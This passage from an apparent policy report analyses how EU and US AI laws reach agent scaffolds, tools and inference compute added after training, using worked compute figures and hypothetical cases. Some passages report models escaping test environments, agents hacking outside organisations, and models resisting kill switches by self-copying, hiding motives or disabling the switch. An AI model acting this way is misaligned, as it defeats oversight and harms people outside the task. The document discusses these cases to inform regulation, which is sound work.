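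Product liability can make a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, even without proof that the seller was careless. Goemans and colleagues list it among the laws that often already make system providers responsible for risk. Whether it applies to agents is less certain, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

The contract between the two companies may include an indemnity, a promise by one to cover the other's losses from a claim. This can determine which company ultimately pays, but it doesn't normally prevent an injured outsider from suing either of them.

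Williams and colleagues point out that liability can cover dangers that no legislator thought to list. But it generally provides compensation only after someone has been harmed, and the injured person has to prove what went wrong inside a system they cannot inspect. In Case B, the developer has the evidence about the model and the outside firm has the evidence about the scaffold, so the hospital may need records from both to show which company was at fault.

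## How does the EU AI Act treat tools, autonomy and later modification?

The European Union's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, the finished products that people use. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes in its online FAQ that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system. The Act has no separate category for agents, so both sets of rules can apply to the same agent, sometimes with a different company responsible for following each set.

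The rules for models are the closer counterpart to the American frontier laws. They apply to the "provider", broadly the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They are strictest for systemic-risk models.

### Two routes to systemic-risk status

Article 51(1)(a) classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

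The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise a provider contesting the presumption to submit anything that bears on the model's capabilities, including "expected tool use". Safeguards are not a valid argument, because the model still poses the risks they are meant to control. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

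Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations and persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced, partly because it will only answer questions in a chat window. A year later, the developer gives the model a terminal and memory. Because the Commission's decision relied partly on the model being limited to chat, the developer would probably have to notify the Commission again and could lose its exemption, even though the training compute hasn't changed.

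The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute and number of users. Point (e) covers evaluations of what the model can do, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission writes that these factors "can be decisive".

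This trigger explicitly lists agent-like properties such as autonomy and tool access, but they serve only as evidence. The Commission must still conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The model's provider bears the resulting duties, even if another firm built the scaffold that made the model seem so capable.

Designation is mainly useful for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. If a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations gets a compute-equivalent gain of 5 from its provider's scaffold, it performs like an unaided model trained with 2 × 10^25 on the benchmark used to measure the gain. The presumption doesn't apply to it, but the Commission could designate it.

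It is less clear whether the Commission could count tools that third parties add. Anyone can connect an open-weight model to almost any tool, so if these counted, every open-weight model would have access to the same tools and the criterion would not help distinguish them. The better reading is probably that the criterion covers the tools that the provider supplies or can expect.

The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025. It does not appear to have announced a designation based on autonomy or tools by early December 2026, and it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. It has also had little need to designate the models behind the best-known agents, if those models already exceed the compute threshold.

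### What counts towards 10^25

Under the guidelines, providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This excludes compute that customers use after release, even to run a powerful agent, because the guidelines interpret recital 111 of the Act, which refers to methods of enhancing a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training and fine-tuning. Compute used purely for evaluations doesn't count either.

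A developer's own use of a scaffold can count toward a model's training compute if it produces training data. When a model is trained on synthetic data that isn't public, the provider must include the compute used to generate that data, including data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100.

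For instance, a developer might run a model with 400 billion weights as an agent, generate a trillion tokens of private transcripts and train the model on the best tenth. Generating them takes

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is 8% of the European threshold.

### One model from pre-training to retirement

The Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large pre-training run. It treats any later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

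The provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life cycle. According to the guidelines, the provider may combine continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Launching an agent that can work unattended for hours looks like a key decision. The duty applies even if the weights are unchanged, whereas California requires a transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model.

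The broad view has a drawback for older models. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a company released a model in June 2025 and builds a new agent on it in late 2026, the agent doesn't create a new model, so the company keeps the 2027 deadline. This holds even though the agent may be much more capable than anything the company sold in 2025.

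### When a modifier becomes a provider

A different test applies when an outside firm modifies a model. The Commission treats the firm as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the mark is

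(3 × 10^25) ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP.

A firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 operations reaches 1% of the threshold, but adding a scaffold, tools and memory doesn't count towards it, however long the agent runs.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of additional data takes more computing power. It expects few modifications to reach the threshold now and says the rule is mainly for the future.

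If a firm can't know or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, a firm that doesn't know this reaches the cutoff with a third of the compute that a firm that does know could use. This gives modifiers a reason to find out the original figure, and some original developers a reason to share it.

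The relative mark can also leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an outside firm adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the presumption threshold of 10^25. But the firm added less than its mark of 3 × 10^24, so by that measure it hasn't become a provider, and the laboratory's own model remains below the threshold. The guidelines leave room to treat the firm as a provider anyway if its changes are significant enough.

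### Could a scaffold meet the underlying test?

The one-third mark is only indicative, and the test is based on changes in capabilities or systemic risk, not on compute. The guidelines also describe fine-tuning as only one way of modifying a model. A firm whose scaffold makes a mediocre hacking model excellent has arguably caused the kind of change the test describes.

One of the Commission's reasons for the test supports the same conclusion. Under that reasoning, a modifier would be responsible when the original provider could not reasonably foresee how the modification would change the systemic risk. This fits an unusually effective scaffold invented after the model's release.

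However, the test begins with a modification of the *model*. The guidelines treat modification and integration as separate steps, referring to a firm that modifies a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system". They also say that control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who made a modification, and that a firm that integrates someone else's model into a product may be a provider of the system.

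The duties would also fit a scaffold builder badly. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model must document the changes, including new training data, and adopt a copyright policy for that data, but a firm that only wrote a scaffold has no such data. The duty to assess systemic risk would make more sense, but the guidelines don't apply it separately.

The test is better read as requiring a change to the model itself, most obviously to its weights. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

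In one situation, a firm can become a model's provider without modifying the model. If the original developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, a firm that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. If the model has systemic risk, the firm takes on the full set of duties, even if it only wrote a scaffold.

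### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

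Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the underlying legal duties. According to the guidelines, it may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to its models.

The safety chapter addresses additions made without retraining. Its Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which can involve adjusting the scaffold, tools and inference compute. The tests must match both what relevant attackers could realistically achieve and the setting in which the company expects people to use the model. A company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent should therefore test it with an equivalent scaffold and tools. A company must also consider how people already integrate similar models into products, if it knows about those integrations, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model.

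When identifying risks, signatories must consider whether the model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods. They must also consider its access to tools and computing power, the level of human oversight and its interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission cites these passages in its answer on agents. It also cites one that suggests safeguards for groups of agents, such as identifying each agent and monitoring incidents.

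Measure 7.6 is the most important provision for this question. It requires each signatory to give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report explaining why the signatory considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more inference compute and a material change in how products integrate the model. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market.

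Under the Code, a scaffold can therefore require a new assessment even if the weights don't change. Companies have some discretion because they judge whether a change is material, and a developer that had already tested its model with the same additions could reasonably decide that the change isn't material. But a company could hardly argue that new tools never matter, since the Code gives them as an example.

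Signatories must also run lighter evaluations during a model's life, at trigger points they choose. The Code suggests defining these by measures such as time, training compute, inference compute or what the model can access. A company could choose only training milestones, but for its most capable models it must normally update the report at least every six months, which limits how long it can overlook a better scaffold.

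These reports go to the AI Office. The Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may learn less about a new agent than the regulator does.

### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. The European Commission interprets this to include a malfunction of a model that directly or indirectly leads to

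- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights, including by the model itself.

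Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and it doesn't require the model to have deceived its developer. An agent can cause a reportable incident by seriously injuring one person, or by causing serious damage to property without hurting anyone.

The Code sets a deadline for the first report, counted from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

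The attack on Hugging Face fits the European definition much better than the Californian one. However, the phrase "related to the model" might refer only to attacks *on* a model and not to attacks by one. But if the customer data sets that OpenAI's agents reached contained personal information, the incident might also qualify as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The Commission's treatment of an earlier incident supports the broader reading. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Citing Euractiv, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report required under the AI Act. The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until August.

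### Does the Act cover models still being tested?

Many of the 2026 incidents happened during testing, and some EU lawmakers disagree with the Commission about whether the Act applied. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament believe current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They include Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

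Both sides can find support in the text. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and its definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, describes the Act as product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". But under recital 114, providers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life cycle. They may also have to notify the Commission before training is complete.

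Regnier's position is strongest for a model already on the EU market. This could include an experimental version that the company has trained further but not released, because the Commission treats all stages of one model's development as the same model. The position is weakest for an entirely new model that the company never sells.

The dispute matters less for scaffolds because they are often added, without retraining, to a model that is already on sale, like the one in Case A. If that model's provider tests a new agent internally and the agent escapes, the provider can't easily argue that the model isn't on the market yet.

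### Agents as AI systems

The Act's rules for AI systems cover the whole agent, including its scaffold. They ban certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and require systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI. They also impose much heavier duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed most of the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

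Whether these duties apply depends on what the system is for, not on its capability or autonomy. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists safety components in critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications among its examples of high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if it runs on a small model, while an agent that can break into corporate networks may not be if its maker sells it as a general programming assistant.

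The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 address agents more directly. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they would treat connected agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose as one system, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the work among them. Human involvement wouldn't remove high-risk status either. These points help classify a product, but they don't make autonomy a trigger for the Act's rules.

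Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* refers to guidelines on general-purpose AI published on 18 July 2026. The year is probably an error, since the 2025 guidelines are dated 18 July 2025.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or recall it.

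The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, and another about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The questions on monitoring after release are probably the most likely to reveal how a company handles a new agent on an old model.

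In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. An investigation can range from written questions to formal proceedings, and a request for information doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

Critics doubt that the AI Office can use its powers well. It has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express. Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, both think it needs more people and technical expertise. Pandit also told Soares that a provider could respond to a restriction by shutting down one model and switching to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can require, perhaps including limits on internet access, which is part of the scaffold, until a company has fixed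 the problem.

The AI Office is also considering closer inspection. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which independent experts would have employee-like access to a company for an extended period. They might see models used only inside the company, deployment logs and incident records, which could let them notice a powerful new agent before its launch. For now, the Commission is only collecting proposals.

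### Cases A, B and C in Europe

The European rules apply to Case A more clearly than the state laws do. The developer is the provider of a systemic-risk model, and its duty to assess the model continues when it launches the agent. If the developer has signed the Code, it must complete a new assessment before the launch if the new tools, memory and longer running time materially undermine its earlier justification. But if the model came out before August 2025, the developer has until August 2027 to comply with the Act's duties.

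The agent is also an AI system. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own models, so one regulator can examine both the weights and the scaffold. According to Mondaq, this supervision extends to systems built by another company in the same group, which makes it harder for a company to avoid it by moving the scaffold to a subsidiary.

In Case B, the outside firm is the provider of an AI system but probably not of a model, because it hasn't changed the model and has used no training compute. The firm must follow the rules for systems, but a tool for finding security flaws won't necessarily be high-risk. National authorities would supervise the agent, while the AI Office would supervise the model inside it.

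Most of the duty to assess systemic risk therefore stays with the original developer. Under the Code, the developer must test for integrations that it plans or knows about, and it may have to update its report if customers materially change how they use the model. It can only do this if it learns of the change. The Code helps by requiring signatories to tell other firms and users how to report serious incidents, but it doesn't require outside firms to use those channels.

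The developer must give the firm documentation on the model's capabilities and limits, and the firm can complain to the AI Office if it believes the developer has broken the Act. The firm could use the documentation to set sensible limits on its agent, but it would still have no duty to assess the agent's systemic risk.

The EU AI Act treats Case C very differently. The open-weight model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so it is presumed to have systemic risk, and publishing the weights doesn't exempt its developer from the strictest duties. If the developer put the model on the EU market, it must consider the scaffolds and tools that users are likely to add, and it must keep assessing the risk after release.

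The developer might try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve. A model trained with five times the compute of the European threshold may still be well behind the leaders when the best models have used more than 10^26 operations. The Commission would consider the model's compute and benchmark results, and evidence from elaborate scaffolds could weaken the developer's argument.

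The user in Case C is not a provider of the model, because the scaffold adds nothing toward the one-third mark of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Even fine-tuning with 10^23 operations would reach only 0.6% of that mark. If the user runs the agent privately and doesn't sell it, the duties on companies that sell AI systems don't apply either.

The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU market, but the user would still have the copy already downloaded.

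## How could a statute be written to reach capability added after training?

Legislators in California who wanted to reach additions like those in Cases A, B and C would find that SB 53 already lists what a new definition should achieve. Section 22757.14, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, sets criteria for the department's yearly review of the law's definitions. The department must consider the views of stakeholders and similar thresholds in federal or international rules, and it must also ask three practical questions:

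- Can people tell, before they train or deploy a model, whether the law will cover them?
- Is the answer simple to work out?
- Can anyone besides the developer verify it?

Training compute does well on the first two. A developer has to budget for a training run before starting it, and working out the total takes a few multiplications. Verification is harder because only the company knows the true figure. Suppose an outsider learns that a company trained a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips did useful work 40% of the time, the total was about 6.9 × 10^25, below the American threshold. At 60%, it was just over 10^26.

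A scaffold does worse on all three criteria because the developer may not know at release who will build one, nobody has a simple measure of how much capability it adds, and it may run where outsiders can't see it. The criteria therefore favour leaving the trigger as it is, although the department must also keep the definitions in line with technological developments.

The department considered only comments received before 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed nothing filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

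### SB 1047 and "by any means"

California has considered a definition broad enough to cover any scaffold. SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, defined a post-training modification as a change "by any means" to a model's capabilities after training. Its examples included further training, giving the model access to tools or data, removing safeguards and combining the model with other software.

This definition made the safety duty very demanding in the first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding hazardous capabilities while allowing for a margin of safety and possible post-training modifications. A capability counted even if outside experts could bring it out only by modifying the model.

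Critics replied that no developer could foresee everything others might build. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that the bill would punish original developers for misuse they could not predict. The objection was strongest for open-weight models. Developers would also have found it nearly impossible to keep a promise about every future scaffold.

The California Legislature gave way on much of this in later versions of the bill. One version let developers decide whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The final text required reasonable care and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the responsible developer of the new version.

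The bill still covered scaffolds. A copy of a covered model combined with other software was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to assess the risk before offering one to the public. The developer in Case A would therefore have had to assess the risk before launching its agent. In Case B, the original developer would have had to consider agents like the outside firm's, but the firm would have had no such duty. The final bill would not have covered Case C, because its threshold was 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. An early version might have, since it also covered models expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

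Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and that it applied strict standards to basic functions.

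None of these reasons was an objection to counting tools and scaffolds as modifications, and the point about smaller models supports covering Case C. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the compute trigger and left out the broad definition. He may have accepted the same threshold because SB 53's duties are much lighter.

The broad definition affected what a covered developer had to consider, while compute and cost still determined who was covered. Later drafters could reuse this approach, which let a company tell in advance that the bill applied to it, even if the resulting duty was hard to perform.

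### Counting inference compute

A more mechanical approach is to adjust the training total for the computing that a model uses on each task. One possible rule is

adjusted compute = training compute × √R,

where R is the inference compute spent on a task divided by the amount needed for one unaided attempt. A hundredfold increase in inference compute would then count as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. The model in Case C, trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would pass 10^26 when R rose above 4. Someone who made five attempts at each step and kept the best would be over the threshold.

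The square root is only a guess at the exchange rate, and older estimates don't support any single rate. The LATS scaffold used about 80 times the inference compute for a gain above 10, close to the formula's 9. Chain-of-thought prompting used about 10 times the compute for a gain above 9, but the formula gives only 3. An exponent chosen to fit chain-of-thought would imply a gain of about 65 for LATS.

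R also depends on how people use the model. A developer that releases a model in June cannot know that somebody will make 1,000 attempts per task in October, so the rule fails California's test of whether a company can know in advance.

Outsiders would have trouble checking, too. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 attempts at a million-token job would take 8 × 10^20 operations. A hundred rented chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would finish in under six hours. SB 1047 would have imposed a "know your customer" rule on operators of computing clusters, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but that rule was aimed at the far larger rentals needed to train an advanced model.

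Legislators could make the rule more predictable by counting inference compute only at the highest setting the developer itself sells. This would cover a company that trains a model just below the threshold and offers it with heavy inference compute, but it would miss Case C, where a stranger supplies the compute. In Cases A and B the model is already over the threshold, so a higher total would change nothing unless the statute added further duties at a second, higher threshold.

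A deeper problem with relying on inference compute is that some of the largest capability gains do not use more of it. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness than without it, and cost less to run at every setting. A formula based on inference compute would rate the stronger agent as the weaker one.

Supporters could answer that the rule need not catch every gain, because making many attempts is one of the few ways to get more from a weak model without new ideas. That is a reasonable argument for treating a rise in inference compute as a reason to test again, as the EU's Code of Practice does. It is a weaker argument for using the formula as a trigger, because the formula would precisely measure a quantity that only sometimes tracks the danger.

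### Capability triggers

A law could instead apply to any model or agent that reaches a set score on a test of dangerous capability, whatever produced the score. In principle, this covers all three cases. Which systems it covers in practice would depend on who runs the test and which scaffold they use.

Suppose a law covers models that score at least 60 points on a hacking test. A model scores 35 in a chat window, 58 in a standard scaffold and 66 in the best scaffold its developer has built. If the law specifies the standard scaffold, the model is exempt. If it specifies the best scaffold anyone could build, this model is covered, but a developer whose model has scored below 60 in every test cannot know whether that model is exempt. The 58 is also uncertain, because identical runs of coding agents have differed by as much as 6 points.

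The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects to a proposed federal framework on more basic grounds. There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement, or even cyber and weapons capability. The framework would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop these methods later, together with the firms whose models would be tested. Those firms know their models best, but they also have an interest in tests that their models don't trigger.

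The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows why a capability definition needs a test. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It separately defines an advanced AI system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations. A developer can apply the compute definition when it plans a training run, but nobody could apply the superintelligence definition without first deciding what to measure.

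Combining a low compute threshold with a capability test would answer part of the objection. A statute might require every developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations to run a public body's test in a scaffold maintained by that body. Each run would have a fixed budget, and the score would be averaged over ten runs. Only developers whose models scored above a set level would face the full duties. A developer would know in advance that it had to run the test, but not the result. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat the test, which they can't do with a training run.

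The public body would have to replace its tests as developers trained models on similar tasks, and update its scaffold as better ones appeared. The cost would be permanent, but much smaller than that of supervising every firm that builds on a model.

With this design, the developer in Case C would have to test its model, and a high score would bring it under the law before it published the weights. The law would still not cover the user, or the outside firm in Case B unless builders also had to test their products, because testing with a standard scaffold doesn't show what a model can do with an unusually good one. Coverage in Case A would depend on whether the developer had to repeat the test when it launched the agent.

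### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large developer as a business, using a threshold such as its spending on AI research and development. Once a company passes the threshold, the law can cover its models, its agents and its internal use of both. A new scaffold doesn't affect whether the company is covered.

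The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts part of this idea. It keeps the 10^26 trigger but divides frontier developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending, which it adds up over the preceding 36 months and across affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | AI-related development spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
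| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

Spending is a better sign of frontier work than revenue. A laboratory that earns $30 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI falls well below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Over three years it would earn $90 million and spend $1.2 billion, which would make it a large developer under the federal bill if it has trained a frontier model.

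A test based on AI spending could also help with a problem that Lawfare raised about firms that fine-tune open-weight models. If the original model's training compute counts, Airbnb, which uses the Qwen models extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. If it doesn't count, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey might deploy models near the frontier without being covered. The article suggests counting the model's cumulative compute but narrowing which companies qualify as developers. A spending test could do some of that narrowing, because a large travel company can have high revenue without spending heavily on AI development.

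A company can usually predict its own spending, but verifying it is harder because accounts don't always separate AI development from other engineering. The bill tries to prevent accounting tricks by counting expenditure whether a company expenses it at once or spreads it over several years. But it also counts money spent on security and evaluation. A developer that spends $980 million on building models and $30 million on testing them would pass the $1 billion mark because of the testing. This slightly penalises spending that the law should encourage.

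A company trigger would not cover dangerous agents built by small companies. A firm of ten people, for example, might build the agent in Case B. The FRONTIER Act would not cover that firm even if it spent $2 billion, because it has not trained a frontier model. Defenders of the company approach can answer that most advances still come from a few well-funded developers, which run the strongest agents internally before anyone else has them. On that evidence, a company trigger works well for Case A.

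Case C again depends on the original developer. If a very large company released the open-weight model, a true company trigger would cover the release even though training the model took only 5 × 10^25 operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company's duties would mostly concern its frontier models, and this model is not one. Neither the company trigger nor the Act would cover the user.

### Duties on agents, permissions and shutdown

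The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest to making the agent the subject of a frontier law. It defines an AI system to include software, hardware or any tool that "operates autonomously" by using AI. A system is covered if developing it took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that operates such technology, or a system that incorporates it, if the company offers the technology to others and had at least $500 million in revenue from it the year before.

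"Developed" is broader than "trained" and could include computing used for experiments or for testing an agent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the test as the cost of training the system, which is narrower than the text. The difference might matter to a developer that spent $80 million on a final training run and $40 million on experiments and testing.

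A cost threshold also moves as computing becomes cheaper. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys

(10^8 ÷ 2) × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

At $1 an hour, it buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with 10^26 operations would exceed the cost threshold at the first price but not at the second, even though its capability would be the same.

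Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident. When it writes the rules, it would also have to consider milder measures, including slowing inference, limiting a particular capability and reverting to an earlier version. Milder measures suit agents well because removing an agent's network access or cutting its computing budget may stop the danger while hospitals and other customers keep using the model for ordinary work.

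Rep. Ted Lieu, who introduced the bill with Rep. Nathaniel Moran, said in October that companies must be able to turn a system off "if it's got capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. The main advantage of a shutdown duty over an assessment before release is that it can work even when nobody predicted what a scaffold would add.

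A duty to install a kill switch depends on the switch working. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models may resist by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that models have already tried all three. An agent that can edit its scaffold could disable a switch placed there. A company that controls the servers can cut power or access from outside, which is much harder for an agent to prevent, but this would not stop copies already running elsewhere. Regular drills, in which the company stops an agent mid-task, would show whether the duty had been met in practice.

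The developer in Case A would be covered if it earned enough from the model. The bill would also reach Case B in a way that SB 53 does not. If the outside firm earned $500 million from its agent, it could be covered as the operator of a system that incorporates the technology. If it earned less, the original developer would still need the means to suspend an account or pattern of use that the department identified as a risk, and could therefore cut off the firm's access to the model. The bill would not reach Case C, because training that model would cost about $69 million at $2 an hour, and neither its developer nor its user necessarily sells access to it. The bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

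A different statute could apply based on the permissions a company gives an agent. For example, any company that lets an agent run code and use the internet for more than four hours without approval might have to keep logs and get a person's approval for listed actions, such as moving money or changing passwords. The company chooses these settings, so it would know in advance whether the law applied, and a customer could check them.

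But permissions are a poor measure of capability. The rule would cover a clumsy agent that sorts photographs overnight and exempt a skilled hacking agent that stopped for approval every three hours and 59 minutes. Legislators could restrict the rule to agents built on models above a compute threshold and to particular combinations of tools. This would exclude most of the harmless agents, but also Case C. Without the restriction, the rule would apply to the user in Case C, but an inspector would be unlikely to find one person's agent on rented machines.

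### Reassessment after release

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, deals with Case A most directly. It defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and gives a new feature as an example. SB 53 leaves a similar phrase undefined. Under the federal definition, an agent with a terminal, memory and permission to work for hours qualifies even if the model's weights don't change, so the developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it launched the agent.

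The definition also lists the release of a model's weights as an example. A developer above the threshold would therefore have to report on its model at the last point when it could still keep the weights private.

The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and someone has to decide when an assessment is necessary. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the criteria, which may be too little time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

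The bill's definition also gives some support to the argument that computing used for a scaffold counts towards the compute trigger of 10^26 operations, because the bill includes computing used for any "other substantial modification". In most cases, though, a scaffold would add too little to change whether a model reaches that threshold.

For very large developers, the bill also requires a licensed independent organisation to report at least every six months, without waiting for a launch, on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, covering internal use as well as use by third parties. If better scaffolds appeared at random times, the average wait for the next report would be at most three months, compared with six for a yearly review. The organisation also judges whether the developer's framework is good enough, which may not be part of an Illinois auditor's task.

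Software companies will object that their products change every week. If each new tool might need a report, a developer could delay useful features or file so many reports that nobody reads them. The word "significant" helps, but there is still much room for dispute about what it covers.

A clearer rule would require a new assessment for any product that exceeds the limits the developer has already tested. The developer would list in its release report the tools, memory, running time and inference budget used in testing. If it had tested its model with a terminal, a running time of 12 hours and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, it could sell any agent within those limits without further assessment, but a version that ran for 24 hours would need a new one. The developer would know before launch whether a product needed assessment, and an outsider could check by comparing the product's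 settings with the published report. The rule would also give developers a reason to test broadly at release, since they could then sell more products without reassessment.

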